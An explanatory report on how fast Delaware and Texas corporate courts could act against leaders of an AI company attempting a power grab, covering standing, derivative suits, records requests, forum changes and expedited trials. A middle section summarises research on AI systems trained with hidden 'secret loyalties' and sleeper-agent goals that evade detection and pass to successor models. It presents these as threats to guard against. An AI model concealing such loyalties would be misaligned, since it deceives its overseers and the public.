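# How Fast Corporate Courts Can Act Against an Insider Power Grab at an AI Company

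## What corporate courts can order, and what an insider power grab would involve

Corporate courts settle disputes over who runs a company and whether those people have been loyal to it. The best known in the United States is the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court for corporate disputes in the state where most large American companies are incorporated. Its judges can award money. They can also order people to act, forbid them from acting or make them hand over property, and in urgent cases they can do so within days. An insider power grab is an attempt by leaders or staff of an AI developer to use its systems to gain power that no lawful process gave them. The question is whether a court could act in time to stop a company's leaders from doing this.

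No court appears to have heard a case about an insider power grab at an AI company, so the evidence has to come from ordinary corporate disputes over mergers, votes and pay. In those disputes, judges have used the same powers against less dangerous conduct.

### The Court of Chancery and its orders

Delaware's constitution of 1792 moved equity cases from the common pleas judges to a chancellor, whose court began work in October 1793, according to the Delaware Public Archives' *Court of Equity*. Equity is the body of rules that English chancellors developed for disputes in which the ordinary courts, called courts of law, could give no adequate remedy. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Jurisdiction of the Court of Chancery* still defines the court's general powers by those the British High Court of Chancery had before the American colonies broke away. The chancellor still may not hear a case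 where a sufficient remedy exists at law, as the law firm MacElree notes. The court now has one Chancellor and six Vice Chancellors, who serve 12-year terms and decide cases without a jury, according to its *Judicial Officers*. The losing side can appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

A court can award damages, which are money, or equitable relief, which is an order to do or not do something or to hand over specific property. Suppose an executive copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, onto servers he controls. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If the company sued for damages, it would have to prove the copying and its losses and then wait for a judgment, and the executive could go on running the model in the meantime. If it sued for equitable relief, it would ask the judge to order him to stop using the copy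 and give it back, and it could ask for a provisional version of that order before any trial. Chancery judges do award money when they find that a director has breached a duty, but a damages award would not stop someone intent on seizing power, who may be able to pay it out of what he gains.

Equitable orders bind persons, so an order can't by itself stop a server or a running model, and someone has to switch the machine off. The judge addresses the order to the defendants, and under the court's rules it also covers their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, along with anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with them. Those who disobey risk contempt of court, which can mean fines or jail. At an ordinary company, the reliance on people is seldom a weakness, because a defiant chief executive needs engineers, finance staff and lawyers to carry out his instructions, and each of them would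 risk contempt by doing so. It would be a serious weakness at a company whose leaders had replaced most of those people with AI systems, because a judge can't fine or jail an AI system.

The claim in such a case would usually be breach of fiduciary duty. Directors, officers and controlling stockholders (those with enough votes, or equivalent power, to direct the company) have a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its stockholders. An executive who secretly trained the company's model to serve him personally would breach the duty of loyalty on almost any reading. Conduct with a business explanation is harder to challenge. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges presume that directors without a personal stake in a decision made it in good faith and on adequate information, and they do not second-guess the decision unless a challenger rebuts that presumption.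 A board that limited access to its strongest model to four executives on security grounds could rely on the rule until somebody produced evidence of another motive.

A plaintiff who wants an order before trial must also show a threat of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not adequately repair. Lost profits usually don't qualify because a court can calculate them, but the loss of voting control often does. A successful power grab would easily qualify, if only because the winner might no longer obey the court. But the plaintiff would struggle to show that the harm is real and imminent using only the documents and witnesses available in the first days of a case.

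### Who can go to court

Judges do not open cases on their own initiative. Someone with standing, the legal right to bring the claim, has to file one.

The company can sue in its own name if its board decides to. This is potentially the fastest route, since the board has the records, can call on the staff, and can dismiss the insider as well as sue. It fails if the directors are the insiders, depend on them, or do not know what is happening.

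When the board does not sue, a stockholder sometimes can. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette*, a stockholder may sue directly, often for a whole class, if the stockholders suffered the harm and would receive the remedy. *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* (Rutz, 2026) reports a current example. Union pension funds and other stockholders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, have brought a proposed class action in the Court of Chancery against Mark Zuckerberg and the company's directors. The plaintiffs want to halt a share plan that they say would let him sell billions of dollars in stock while cementing his voting control.

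If the company suffered the harm, the claim belongs to the company, and a stockholder can sue only on its behalf, in a derivative suit. In Delaware, the stockholder must either ask the board to sue or show demand futility, meaning that asking would be pointless because too many directors are compromised.

Model weights and computing power are company property, so much of what an insider would do to gain power would give rise to derivative claims. Courts elsewhere also enforce the distinction between derivative and individual claims. The Texas Business Court, which opened in September 2024, dismissed an owner's individual claim over corporate property because the owner had neither sued derivatively nor pleaded a separate harm, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026).

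Employees, customers and members of the public have no standing to bring these claims, even though an engineer is more likely than a pension fund to notice that something is wrong with a model. An engineer who owns stock can sue as a stockholder, but otherwise has to persuade someone with standing to sue.

### Where the AI developers have their legal home

A company can incorporate in a state where it has no offices, and American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among the company, its directors and its stockholders. These suits often have to be filed in that state too, because many companies' charters or bylaws require it. Delaware also makes it easier to sue directors and senior officers of its corporations, who by statute consent to its courts hearing claims about how they do their jobs.

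Anthropic describes itself as a Delaware public benefit corporation in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on October 26 for a stock-market listing. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust with financially disinterested trustees generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Once the listing completes, the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a company of their own. They would then probably count as controlling stockholders and owe fiduciary duties as such. Unusually for a founder-led company, a board majority that the founders did not elect could bring the company's claims against them.

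In Delaware, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty itself only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. An ordinary claim of disloyalty has no such minimum. The outsiders whose interests the directors must weigh cannot bring either kind of suit. Anthropic plans to issue its employees a class of stock with a vote on limited matters and no economic rights. It is an open question whether one of those shares would entitle its holder to sue derivatively.

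OpenAI filed a new certificate of incorporation in Delaware after working with regulators there and in California, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post by an incorporation service. As part of this change, completed in October 2025, the nonprofit behind the company promised to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. Delaware's attorney general is also to receive advance notice of significant governance changes, as Delaware News reported in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions and considers the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security matters. Because OpenAI made these promises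 to public officials, a state attorney general may also be able to sue. OpenAI took a step towards selling shares to the public with a confidential filing in June 2026, which the Associated Press reported in *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it* (2026).

Google formed its parent, Alphabet, as a Delaware corporation in 2015. Meta was also a Delaware corporation in early 2025, but it was considering a move, possibly to Texas, according to Sherwood News' *Meta mulls reincorporating out of Delaware*. It seems to have stayed, since its stockholders went to the Delaware Court of Chancery in October 2026.

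The exception is xAI, which was acquired by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, according to Axios's *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026). It intends to rely on Texas law to fend off hostile bidders and activist investors, according to a filing described in Reuters's *SpaceX would get enhanced protection from Texas laws, filing says* (2026). A&O Shearman reports that SpaceX has also adopted a rule that only holders of at least 3% of its shares may sue derivatively, and a clause that sends securities class actions to private arbitration. For a company worth a trillion dollars, 3% is $30 billion of stock.

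A federal court in Texas has enforced a bylaw of this type, in *Gusinsky v. Reynolds*. The plaintiff, who owned 100 shares of Southwest Airlines, sued over the board's decision to end free checked bags. The judge upheld the ownership threshold and dismissed the case for good. Texas legislators wanted to discourage suits like this, but the threshold applies regardless of subject, so it would also block a small stockholder who had evidence of something far worse.

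A company can also change its legal home. When Tesla moved from Delaware to Texas, it adopted a bylaw that sent stockholder suits to Texas courts, and Vice Chancellor Bonnie David enforced it against three derivative suits filed in Delaware before the move was complete. At Dell Technologies, which won approval for the same move in June 2026, Michael Dell and the private equity firm Silver Lake held enough votes to approve it without other stockholders' support. Insiders who control the votes could therefore, in principle, change which court hears a case and which rules apply, as well as contest the facts, and each change would delay the plaintiffs.

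### Routes to an insider power grab

The most developed account of how insiders might proceed is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a very small group could seize a state. They consider leaders of AI projects among the most likely to attempt this, alongside heads of state and military officials.

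One route is through secret loyalties. An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to follow the law and its published rules while covertly advancing one person's interests. A chief executive who had already replaced staff with obedient AI systems could direct them to train the next generation to be loyal to him. That generation would then build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually into systems that a military buys and deploys. No human other than the executive would need to know. The paper cites laboratory demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide a trained-in goal until conditions allow them to act on it. It expects careful testing before any military use, but says detection could still fail, especially if the company is technically well ahead of the people checking its work.

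The other route is exclusive access to powerful AI. Executives or officials could reserve the strongest systems for themselves, citing security or productivity, and use them for weapons design, hacking, persuasion or political strategy. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of copies. That person might use them to develop weapons without employees who could blow the whistle, or to take over military systems a state has already deployed. According to the paper, past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

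All of this assumes AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, when the three wrote. They cited a common view among researchers that such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

The two routes pose different problems for a court. A judge who saw proof that an insider had planted a secret loyalty would have little trouble finding a breach of the duty of loyalty, but the plan depends on leaving no proof. Many employees may know about an insider's exclusive access, but its early steps look like the kind of management decisions that the business judgment rule protects. The breach may become provable only when the insider starts to use the systems for himself. The paper recommends audits for secret loyalties, and security strong enough to hold against a company's own senior executives. Both would also produce records that a plaintiff needs.

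### Five intervals

A court's response to a power grab consists of five intervals, and the insiders can keep working during each one until somebody complies with an order.

| Interval | Runs from | Runs to | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first disloyal act | The moment someone with standing learns of it | Logs, audits, whistleblowers |
| Filing | That moment | A complaint and a request for urgent relief | Gathering evidence; for a derivative suit, the demand on the board |
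| Hearing | The complaint | The day a judge hears the parties | Urgency, the calendar, the evidence that each side must produce |
| Order | The hearing | The judge's ruling | The difficulty of the case, and any appeal |
| Compliance | The ruling | The day the people bound by it obey | Their willingness, and the penalties for refusing |

Judges control only how long it takes to hold a hearing and issue an order. With a temporary restraining order, a short emergency freeze, they can cut both steps to days, but in a derivative suit they can take years. Court speed doesn't affect how long a secret loyalty stays hidden, and if a power grab took only weeks, detection alone could take that long.

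The Meta case shows how long these steps take in favourable conditions. Stockholders had sued by October 27, 2026. Rutz's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* (2026) reports that on November 4 the court granted them an early January hearing on a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the judge decides the case. The court rejected Meta's request for a full trial before the share plan's effective date of January 19. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that on November 23 Meta agreed not to issue the shares until after the trial, which is due to begin on April 19, 2027. The stockholders got a halt within about four weeks, without an injunction and almost five months before trial, and Meta put off a $60 billion stock sale as a result.

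Detection took no time in the Meta case because Meta had to make its plan public, and the plan included a date the judge could work back from. Compliance was just as easy, because new shares are worth little unless exchanges, banks and buyers accept them, and none of those would want stock that a court might cancel. But an executive who trained a model to serve him would not announce a date or need an exchange or bank to accept the result.

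## Shareholder suits on the company's behalf: why they take years

Meta's stockholders sued for themselves, as a proposed class. A stockholder who learned that an executive had diverted an AI developer's models or chips would usually need a derivative suit, brought on the company's behalf, because the company would have suffered the loss. Derivative suits go through extra stages before a judge looks at the evidence. A stockholder normally starts by asking for company records, then files a complaint and must defeat a motion to dismiss. Discovery (the exchange of documents and sworn testimony), a trial and an appeal follow, and a committee of directors can take over the case along the way. The executive keeps his job and access throughout unless the board removes him or a judge steps in. A judge can sometimes do so before the court has decided whether the stockholder may sue.

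### Asking for the company's records

Delaware judges dismiss a derivative complaint that lacks specific facts about individual directors, and a plaintiff normally gets no discovery until the complaint survives. Stockholders try to gather those facts beforehand under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing. They must show a credible basis for their suspicion, meaning some evidence that wrongdoing may have occurred. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, they can sue for the records alone.

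Judges try to decide these suits quickly, but one over Amazon's records has lasted three years. A trust that owns Amazon stock asked for the records in October 2023 (Duane Morris, *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Standards*, 2025). It wanted to investigate possible anticompetitive behaviour, over which the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general had sued the company and Italian regulators had fined it €1.3 billion. A magistrate refused the request in May 2024, and the Court of Chancery approved the refusal that October (Margolin and Goldman-Hunt, *Chancery May Have Raised Bar For Books, Records Requests*, 2025). The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in July 2025. Vice Chancellor David then ordered Amazon to produce certain board-level documents, but only about the United States and Italy (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Books and Records Inquiry Limited in Scope by Chancery*, 2025). On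 October 13, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld limits on the records and on where the trust can sue (Corso, Law360, 2026). All of this litigation was about which documents the trust could read and what it could do with them.

Stockholders can inspect fewer company records since Delaware's legislature amended Section 220 in 2025. They now choose from a defined list that includes board minutes, records of board actions and materials that directors received, according to a guide on the legal site Mondaq. To get anything else, such as emails, they generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 law on February 27, 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework*).

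Some recent rulings have favoured stockholders. In March 2026 a divided Delaware Supreme Court ordered Paramount to comply with a records request. The justices allowed the investor to rely on sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, on evidence that emerged after the request, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). On November 5, 2025, a stockholder of Dayforce, a payroll-software company, requested records about the company's sale. Dayforce had produced 54 documents by December 24, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery, and a magistrate held a half-day trial the following June. On August 6, 2026, nine months after the request, the magistrate found a credible basis to investigate how the board had handled the sale, as Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes* reports. The sale had already closed by then.

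Even a fast inspection would probably miss an insider power grab. Minutes record what directors discussed, and an executive who had trained a model to serve him would be unlikely to raise it with the board. Access logs, training records and internal messages would reveal more, but stockholders can't normally get them. Stockholders could ask to see an audit of a model for secret loyalties if the auditors had sent their findings to the board, which is a good reason for a developer to have its auditors report to the board.

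### Demand futility on a nine-member board

Once a stockholder files a complaint, the defendants usually move to dismiss it, arguing that the board should have decided whether the company would sue. Since *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, a 2021 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, judges have answered this by going through the board one director at a time with three questions:

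- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

A yes to any of the questions disqualifies the director. Demand is futile if the judge disqualifies at least half of the directors in office when the stockholder sued. On a nine-member board, that means at least five.

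Suppose a stockholder alleges that an AI developer's chief executive took its strongest model for his own use, with the president's help.

| Director | What the complaint alleges | Disqualified? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Used the model for himself | Yes, personal benefit |
| President | Knowingly arranged the access | Yes, likely liability |
| Chief financial officer | Depends on the chief executive for her job | Yes, not independent |
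| Venture investor | Has most of his fund in the chief executive's other company | Yes, not independent |
| Old friend | Sees the chief executive socially | No, without more |
| Two outside directors | Voted to restrict access to the model on security grounds | No, without signs of bad faith |
| Two outside directors | Never asked who was using the model | No, unless they knowingly ignored warnings |

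The judge would disqualify four of the nine and dismiss the case. The four outside directors may have been careless, but most Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so only disloyalty or bad faith makes liability likely. The plaintiff's best hope of reaching five is to show that the old friend isn't independent. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who co-owned a plane with the company's controlling stockholder, and a similar tie might be enough here. The company could also add independent directors before anyone sued. If five of its nine directors were compromised, adding two independent ones would make the five a minority of eleven.

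The *Zuckerberg* case shows how much harder it is to sue derivatively than directly. Stockholders brought a class action challenging a plan by Facebook, now Meta, to issue nonvoting shares, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before trial. A pension fund then sued derivatively to recover roughly $90 million that the dispute had cost the company. The fund lost because it could not disqualify five of Facebook's nine directors.

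Courts still apply the test strictly. On November 24, 2026, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the private equity firm KKR's 2021 restructuring, in which the founders and others gave up control and tax benefits for $524 million. The plaintiff, a pension fund for steamfitters, had accused the founders of wanting to enrich themselves through a payout with no value to other investors, as Chief Investment Officer's *Pension Fund Sues KKR, Alleging $500M Payout Had ‘No Value’ to Unitholders* reports. The judge found that the board's approval did not "rise to the level of bad faith," so the plaintiff had failed to plead demand futility (Atkins, 2026). The judge did not have to decide whether the payout was fair.

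Plaintiffs also need more than evidence that a founder dominates the company. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal of a suit on behalf of The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court’s Dismissal in Trade Desk Derivative Suit* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs alleged a founder's outsized influence but gave no specific facts showing that directors couldn't use independent judgment. The court ruled 15 days after the parties submitted the case, according to its opinion, *In re The Trade Desk, Inc. Derivative Action* (2025), but the suit began in 2022.

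The test would be especially hard to meet at a company with an independent board. A stockholder who accused Anthropic's founders of misusing its models, for example, would probably fail it, because the founders generally do not choose most of the directors.

Stockholders can also ask the board to sue. In Delaware they seldom do, because by asking they concede that the board is fit to decide, and afterwards they can challenge only whether it refused the request properly. The concession matters less in an emergency, because a stockholder who tried to prove demand futility (that asking the board would be pointless) might still be waiting for the first ruling a year later. A written request would therefore be the better choice if the board is honest, but a serious mistake if the directors are helping the insider, because it would warn them.

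### Committees, discovery and trial

Some complaints survive a motion to dismiss. On March 31, 2026, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss a 2024 suit over an investment fund's asset sale, which Pierson Ferdinand's *YWCA of Rochester v. Hatteras Funds* describes as disastrous. A stockholder who gets this far can continue the suit but may still lose control of it.

A board can appoint a special litigation committee, made up of directors with no stake in the dispute, and give it control over the company's claims. Judges usually pause the suit while the committee investigates, often for about six months. The committee can then pursue the claims, settle them or ask the court to dismiss them. To win dismissal, the company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. Even then, under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Zapata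 v. Maldonado*, the judge can refuse based on their own assessment of the company's interests.

These committees do not always side with the defendants. At Chewy, an online pet-supplies retailer, a committee investigated claims that a private equity firm had structured a transaction to benefit itself at the company's expense. The committee found potentially valuable claims but concluded that settling would be better for the company. The court approved a $29.5 million settlement in June 2026, according to Law360's *Chancery OKs $29.5M Settlement In Chewy Shareholder Suit*.

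In a power grab, an honest committee could be more useful than a stockholder, since it could question staff and examine the models without waiting for discovery. It could also recommend that the board cut off an executive's access while it investigated. But insiders who controlled the board could choose sympathetic members and use the pause to gain time. A judge would examine the committee's independence only after it had reported.

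If no committee takes over, or the judge rejects its request, the parties begin full discovery, in which they collect documents, question witnesses under oath and commission expert reports. A trial may last only a week, but the judge can take months to write a decision, and the losing side can then appeal.

### How the Tesla pay case lost its remedy

The suit over Elon Musk's 2018 pay at Tesla went from complaint to final appeal. Tesla had granted Musk stock options in twelve blocks, each earned when the company met one target for market value and one for revenue or profit. Stockholders approved the grant in March 2018, and one of them sued on June 5, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025).

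The Court of Chancery held a five-day trial in November 2022. In January 2024 it ruled that Musk had controlled the negotiations and that the directors had failed to prove the grant fair. It ordered rescission, which cancels a transaction and puts the parties back where they were before it. Tesla's stockholders voted for the grant again in June, but the court refused to change its decision.

On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the trial court's decision to rescind the deal. The justices had differing views on whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, so they ruled only on rescission. They reasoned that a court rescinding a deal must return both sides to their earlier positions, and no court could give Musk back the six years he had spent meeting the targets. The trial court had considered the rise in value of the shares he already owned enough of a reward.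 The justices disagreed because Tesla had not given him those shares in exchange for this work.

The justices also faulted the trial court for expecting the defendants to suggest a smaller remedy. A plaintiff must show that rescission is possible and support any alternative remedy, and this plaintiff had abandoned his alternatives. They restored the options and awarded $1 in nominal damages.

The delay caused much of the harm. When the stockholder sued, Tesla had not reached the first market-value target of $100 billion, so a court that ruled quickly could have cancelled the options before Musk earned any. By January 2023, two months after the trial, he had earned them all.

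An insider who took a model for himself would have a weaker defence, because he would have given the company nothing in exchange. The Delaware Supreme Court also distinguished rescission from disgorgement, an order to give up profits gained through disloyalty. A court can order disgorgement without restoring the wrongdoer to his earlier position, but the Tesla plaintiff had not asked for it. A stockholder suing over a power grab should ask for disgorgement from the start, along with the return of any property.

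Some of the plaintiff's arguments would be harder to make today. The trial court treated Musk as a controlling stockholder for this deal even though he held only 21.9% of the votes. Under Delaware's 2025 law, a person with less than a third of the votes generally no longer qualifies, as Willkie's *2025 Delaware Year End Review* (2026) explains. The law also created a presumption about which directors are disinterested. Legislators wrote it mainly to protect deals that independent directors or stockholders approve, so it is less clear how much it will affect demand futility.

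### Changing the court during a dispute

Musk reacted to the January 2024 ruling by announcing that Tesla's stockholders would vote on moving the company to Texas. Tesla published the proposal on April 17, together with a bylaw that would send derivative suits to Texas courts. Three sets of stockholders sued in Delaware before the vote, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026). The last of them, led by the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund, filed on June 13. Later that day, holders of 63% of the shares approved the move.

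The Cleveland fund's allegations resemble an early stage of the conduct people worry about at AI companies. The fund claimed that Musk had founded a rival AI company, xAI, while running Tesla, hired Tesla employees to work there, and diverted microchips from Tesla to xAI and X, his social media company. It also accused him of using Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. Rhode Island's public pension fund made related claims in a separate suit, including that xAI was an opportunity belonging to Tesla. A court can order a fiduciary who takes a company's opportunity to hand over the gains, so Musk's stake in xAI may have been at risk.

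No Delaware judge ruled on these claims. The court combined the two suits in January 2025, the defendants moved to dismiss in April, and the parties argued the motions in October. Vice Chancellor David took over the case on April 4, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, KKR Lawsuits Traded by Judges Over Conflict Concerns* reports that this case and the KKR suit both changed judges. David dismissed the Tesla suits on April 13. By then SpaceX had bought xAI, so giving Tesla a share of xAI would have been more complicated for a court than in 2024.

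The plaintiffs had argued that the court should apply the bylaw in force when they sued, which named Delaware. David disagreed, reasoning that stockholders know when they buy that a company can change its bylaws, and that they have no permanent right to a particular court. She stressed that Tesla had announced the Texas bylaw before anyone sued, that stockholders had adopted it within days, and that the defendants had not yet appeared in court. A Delaware corporation may not bar suits over its internal affairs from Delaware's courts, but Tesla was no longer a Delaware corporation when the bylaw took effect.

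Michael Perry, who brought the earliest of the three suits, had asked for Tesla's records in March 2023 and signed a confidentiality agreement that required him to bring any derivative suit based on them in the Court of Chancery. He did so fourteen months later, but David held that the clause existed for Tesla's benefit and that Tesla could waive it.

The law firm Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Tesla’s Texas Forum Bylaw* (2026) points to a footnote in the ruling suggesting that the outcome might differ if the parties had already spent significant time and money on the case. Defendants must object to the choice of court in their first response, so insiders couldn't wait to see how a trial went before switching courts. They could still switch early, when a plaintiff would most need a quick ruling.

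Reincorporating outside Delaware would take some preparation. Tesla needed eight weeks from its announcement to the vote. Insiders who held most of the votes might move faster, especially at a private company. A board can often adopt a forum bylaw without a vote, but a company that stays in Delaware can't use the bylaw to keep these suits out of Delaware courts. Amazon adopted one after a trust that held its shares had asked for its records, and the judge gave the bylaw weight when she required the trust to bring any suit in Delaware, according to the law firm Morris James.

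Reincorporating in another state does not erase liability for earlier conduct. Tesla, which moved from Delaware to Texas, accepted that Delaware law would govern the merits of claims about conduct before the move. Texas law would govern later conduct, so insiders planning ahead would do better to move the company first and act afterwards.

Texas law would also make a new suit harder to start. A 2025 statute, SB 29, lets listed companies require stockholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit. The judge enforced this type of limit in *Gusinsky v. Reynolds*. Tesla adopted a 3% threshold in May 2025, while the suits over xAI were pending in Delaware. The plaintiffs warned David that Tesla would ask a Texas court to apply rules less favourable to them. She declined to compare the two states' laws and found no reason to doubt the integrity or competence of Texas courts.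 A Texas judge might let the threshold block a new suit even though the alleged conduct happened before Tesla adopted it.

SB 29 also strengthened the business judgment rule. At companies it covers, a plaintiff must generally prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Planting a secret loyalty in a model would probably qualify as intentional misconduct, but a policy restricting access on security grounds would be even harder to challenge than it would be in Delaware.

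### The 90-day wait

Texas has no demand futility exception. A stockholder must send the company a written demand describing the wrongdoing and the action requested, then wait 90 days before suing. Many other states follow a similar rule from the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that state legislatures can adopt. The stockholder can sue sooner if the company rejects the demand or if waiting would irreparably injure the company.

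That second exception would matter most in a power grab. A plaintiff with proof that an executive was about to copy the weights could sue the same day, without waiting for the board's answer. But the defendants could dispute the injury and ask the judge to dismiss the case as premature, and the plaintiff would then have to produce evidence of imminent harm for the case to go ahead. A request for urgent relief requires much the same evidence, so the rule should cause little delay when the proof is strong, but it could add three months when the proof is weaker.

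After the suit begins, a Texas judge must pause it for up to 60 days at a time if the company is actively reviewing the claims in good faith. The judge must dismiss it if suitably independent decision-makers conclude, after a reasonable inquiry, that the suit is not in the company's interest. When insiders control the board, they also learn from the letter what the stockholder knows and have time to hide evidence or finish what they started.

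### How long the cases took, and why the hurdles exist

These disputes show how long contested cases can last before they are finally resolved. They are not a representative sample, because they leave out cases that the parties quickly settled or dropped.

| Dispute | Started | Latest ruling | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla pay | June 2018 | December 2025 | 7½ years | Musk kept the options; $1 in damages |
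| The Trade Desk | 2022 | November 2025 | About 3 years | Dismissed for lack of demand |
| Amazon records | October 2023 | October 2026 | 3 years | Limited access to documents |
| KKR payout | August 2024 | November 2026 | 2¼ years | Dismissed for lack of demand |
| Tesla and xAI | June 2024 | April 2026 | 22 months | Dismissed under the Texas bylaw |
| Hatteras fund sale | 2024 | March 2026 | At least 15 months | Allowed to continue |

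A good reason for the hurdles is that a legal claim belongs to the company, and directors normally decide what to do with company property. Suing a chief executive takes up managers' time, costs a great deal and can expose confidential information, so an honest board might reasonably decide against it even when the claim is sound. If any stockholder could overrule the board, the one with the least at stake could decide for everyone else.

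Plaintiffs' lawyers can also have much more at stake than their clients. The man who sued over Musk's pay owned nine shares. The trial court awarded his lawyers $345 million, which the Delaware Supreme Court replaced with four times the value of the hours they had worked. Large fees can encourage lawyers to bring good cases that nobody else would pay for, but also to sue over any unpopular decision and hope for a settlement. A listed AI developer would have another reason to want some protection from such suits, because a competitor could buy a few shares and use a lawsuit to look for its secrets.

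But these rules filter suits largely by who sits on the board, how much stock the plaintiff owns and where the company is incorporated, and they give little weight to how much harm a delay could do. The 90-day rule has an exception for irreparable injury, but the Texas ownership threshold does not.

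## Expedited trials: how Twitter v. Musk reached a trial date in three months

A stockholder who sues on a company's behalf can spend years on pretrial steps. In other corporate disputes, the Court of Chancery has gone from complaint to full trial in under three months by holding an expedited trial, in which the judge shortens the usual steps because delay could cause harm. Unlike a preliminary injunction, the trial produces a final decision on the dispute.

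The best-known recent example is Twitter's 2022 suit to make Elon Musk complete his $44 billion purchase of the company. The judge scheduled the trial for 97 days after Twitter sued, and Musk bought the company before the trial was held.

### The test for a fast trial

Five New York City pension funds sued on February 4, 2025, to challenge Paramount's planned $8 billion merger with Skydance, another media company, and wanted a trial before the deal closed. In *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. Byrne* (2025), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick applied the usual test for expediting a case. The plaintiff must show a "sufficiently colorable claim" and "a sufficient possibility" that irreparable harm is coming. A claim is colorable if it is "essentially a non-frivolous cause of action." The judge does not ask whether the plaintiff will probably win, or even whether the complaint is legally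 sufficient.

The funds alleged that Paramount's controlling stockholder had approved a deal that would pay her hundreds of millions of dollars that other stockholders would not share. McCormick thought the defendants might well have good answers, but she found the claim colorable. She also found a threat of irreparable harm, because stockholders would permanently lose the chance of a better offer if the merger closed first.

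At a hearing on March 3, she told the funds to add Paramount and Skydance as defendants by the end of the day, and gave the new defendants one more day to respond. On March 6 she granted the request. No one knew when the merger would close, so she told the parties to prepare for a decision before April 7, the earliest date the agreement could expire. She called the pace "break-neck" but "doable," and pointed to *FrontFour Capital v. Taube*, in which she had issued a post-trial decision 28 days after the complaint.

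On the same day, she refused the funds a temporary restraining order. The merger had no closing date, so the harm was not imminent enough to justify a freeze. She ordered the defendants to warn the funds before closing, ideally at least five business days ahead, so they could ask again. A plaintiff can therefore get a fast trial on evidence that is too weak to stop the defendant in the meantime.

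Judges require some showing before expediting a case because a fast case is expensive for the defendants and takes the court's time away from other cases. In a 2013 ruling quoted by Delaware Litigation (2013), a legal blog, the judge described weighing those burdens but added that courts rarely refuse to expedite. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opportunity Partners L.P. v. BlackRock*, a judge wrote that an expedited schedule may be "brutally concentrated" or just somewhat shorter than usual.

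Some plaintiffs fail to get a fast hearing. In *Smollar v. Potarazu* (2014), a stockholder of VitalSpring Technologies brought a derivative suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery against the company's chief executive, who was also its only director, and asked for a hearing before a planned sale of the company closed. The judge looked for an "imminent circumstance demanding immediate action" and refused the request because the stockholder had not shown that any harm was imminent, irreparable and more than speculative, according to the National Law Review.

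A plaintiff's delay can also count against a request for a fast schedule. In 2013, a stockholder of Conceptus, a medical-device company, sued over its merger but waited eight days before asking for one. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the judge refused partly because of the wait and partly because he found no colorable claim.

### Twitter v. Musk by the calendar

Musk agreed on April 25, 2022, to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share. In May he began to complain publicly about spam accounts, and on July 8 he sent a letter that purported to end the agreement. Twitter sued on July 12. It asked for an expedited trial and for specific performance, a court order that makes someone do what a contract requires.

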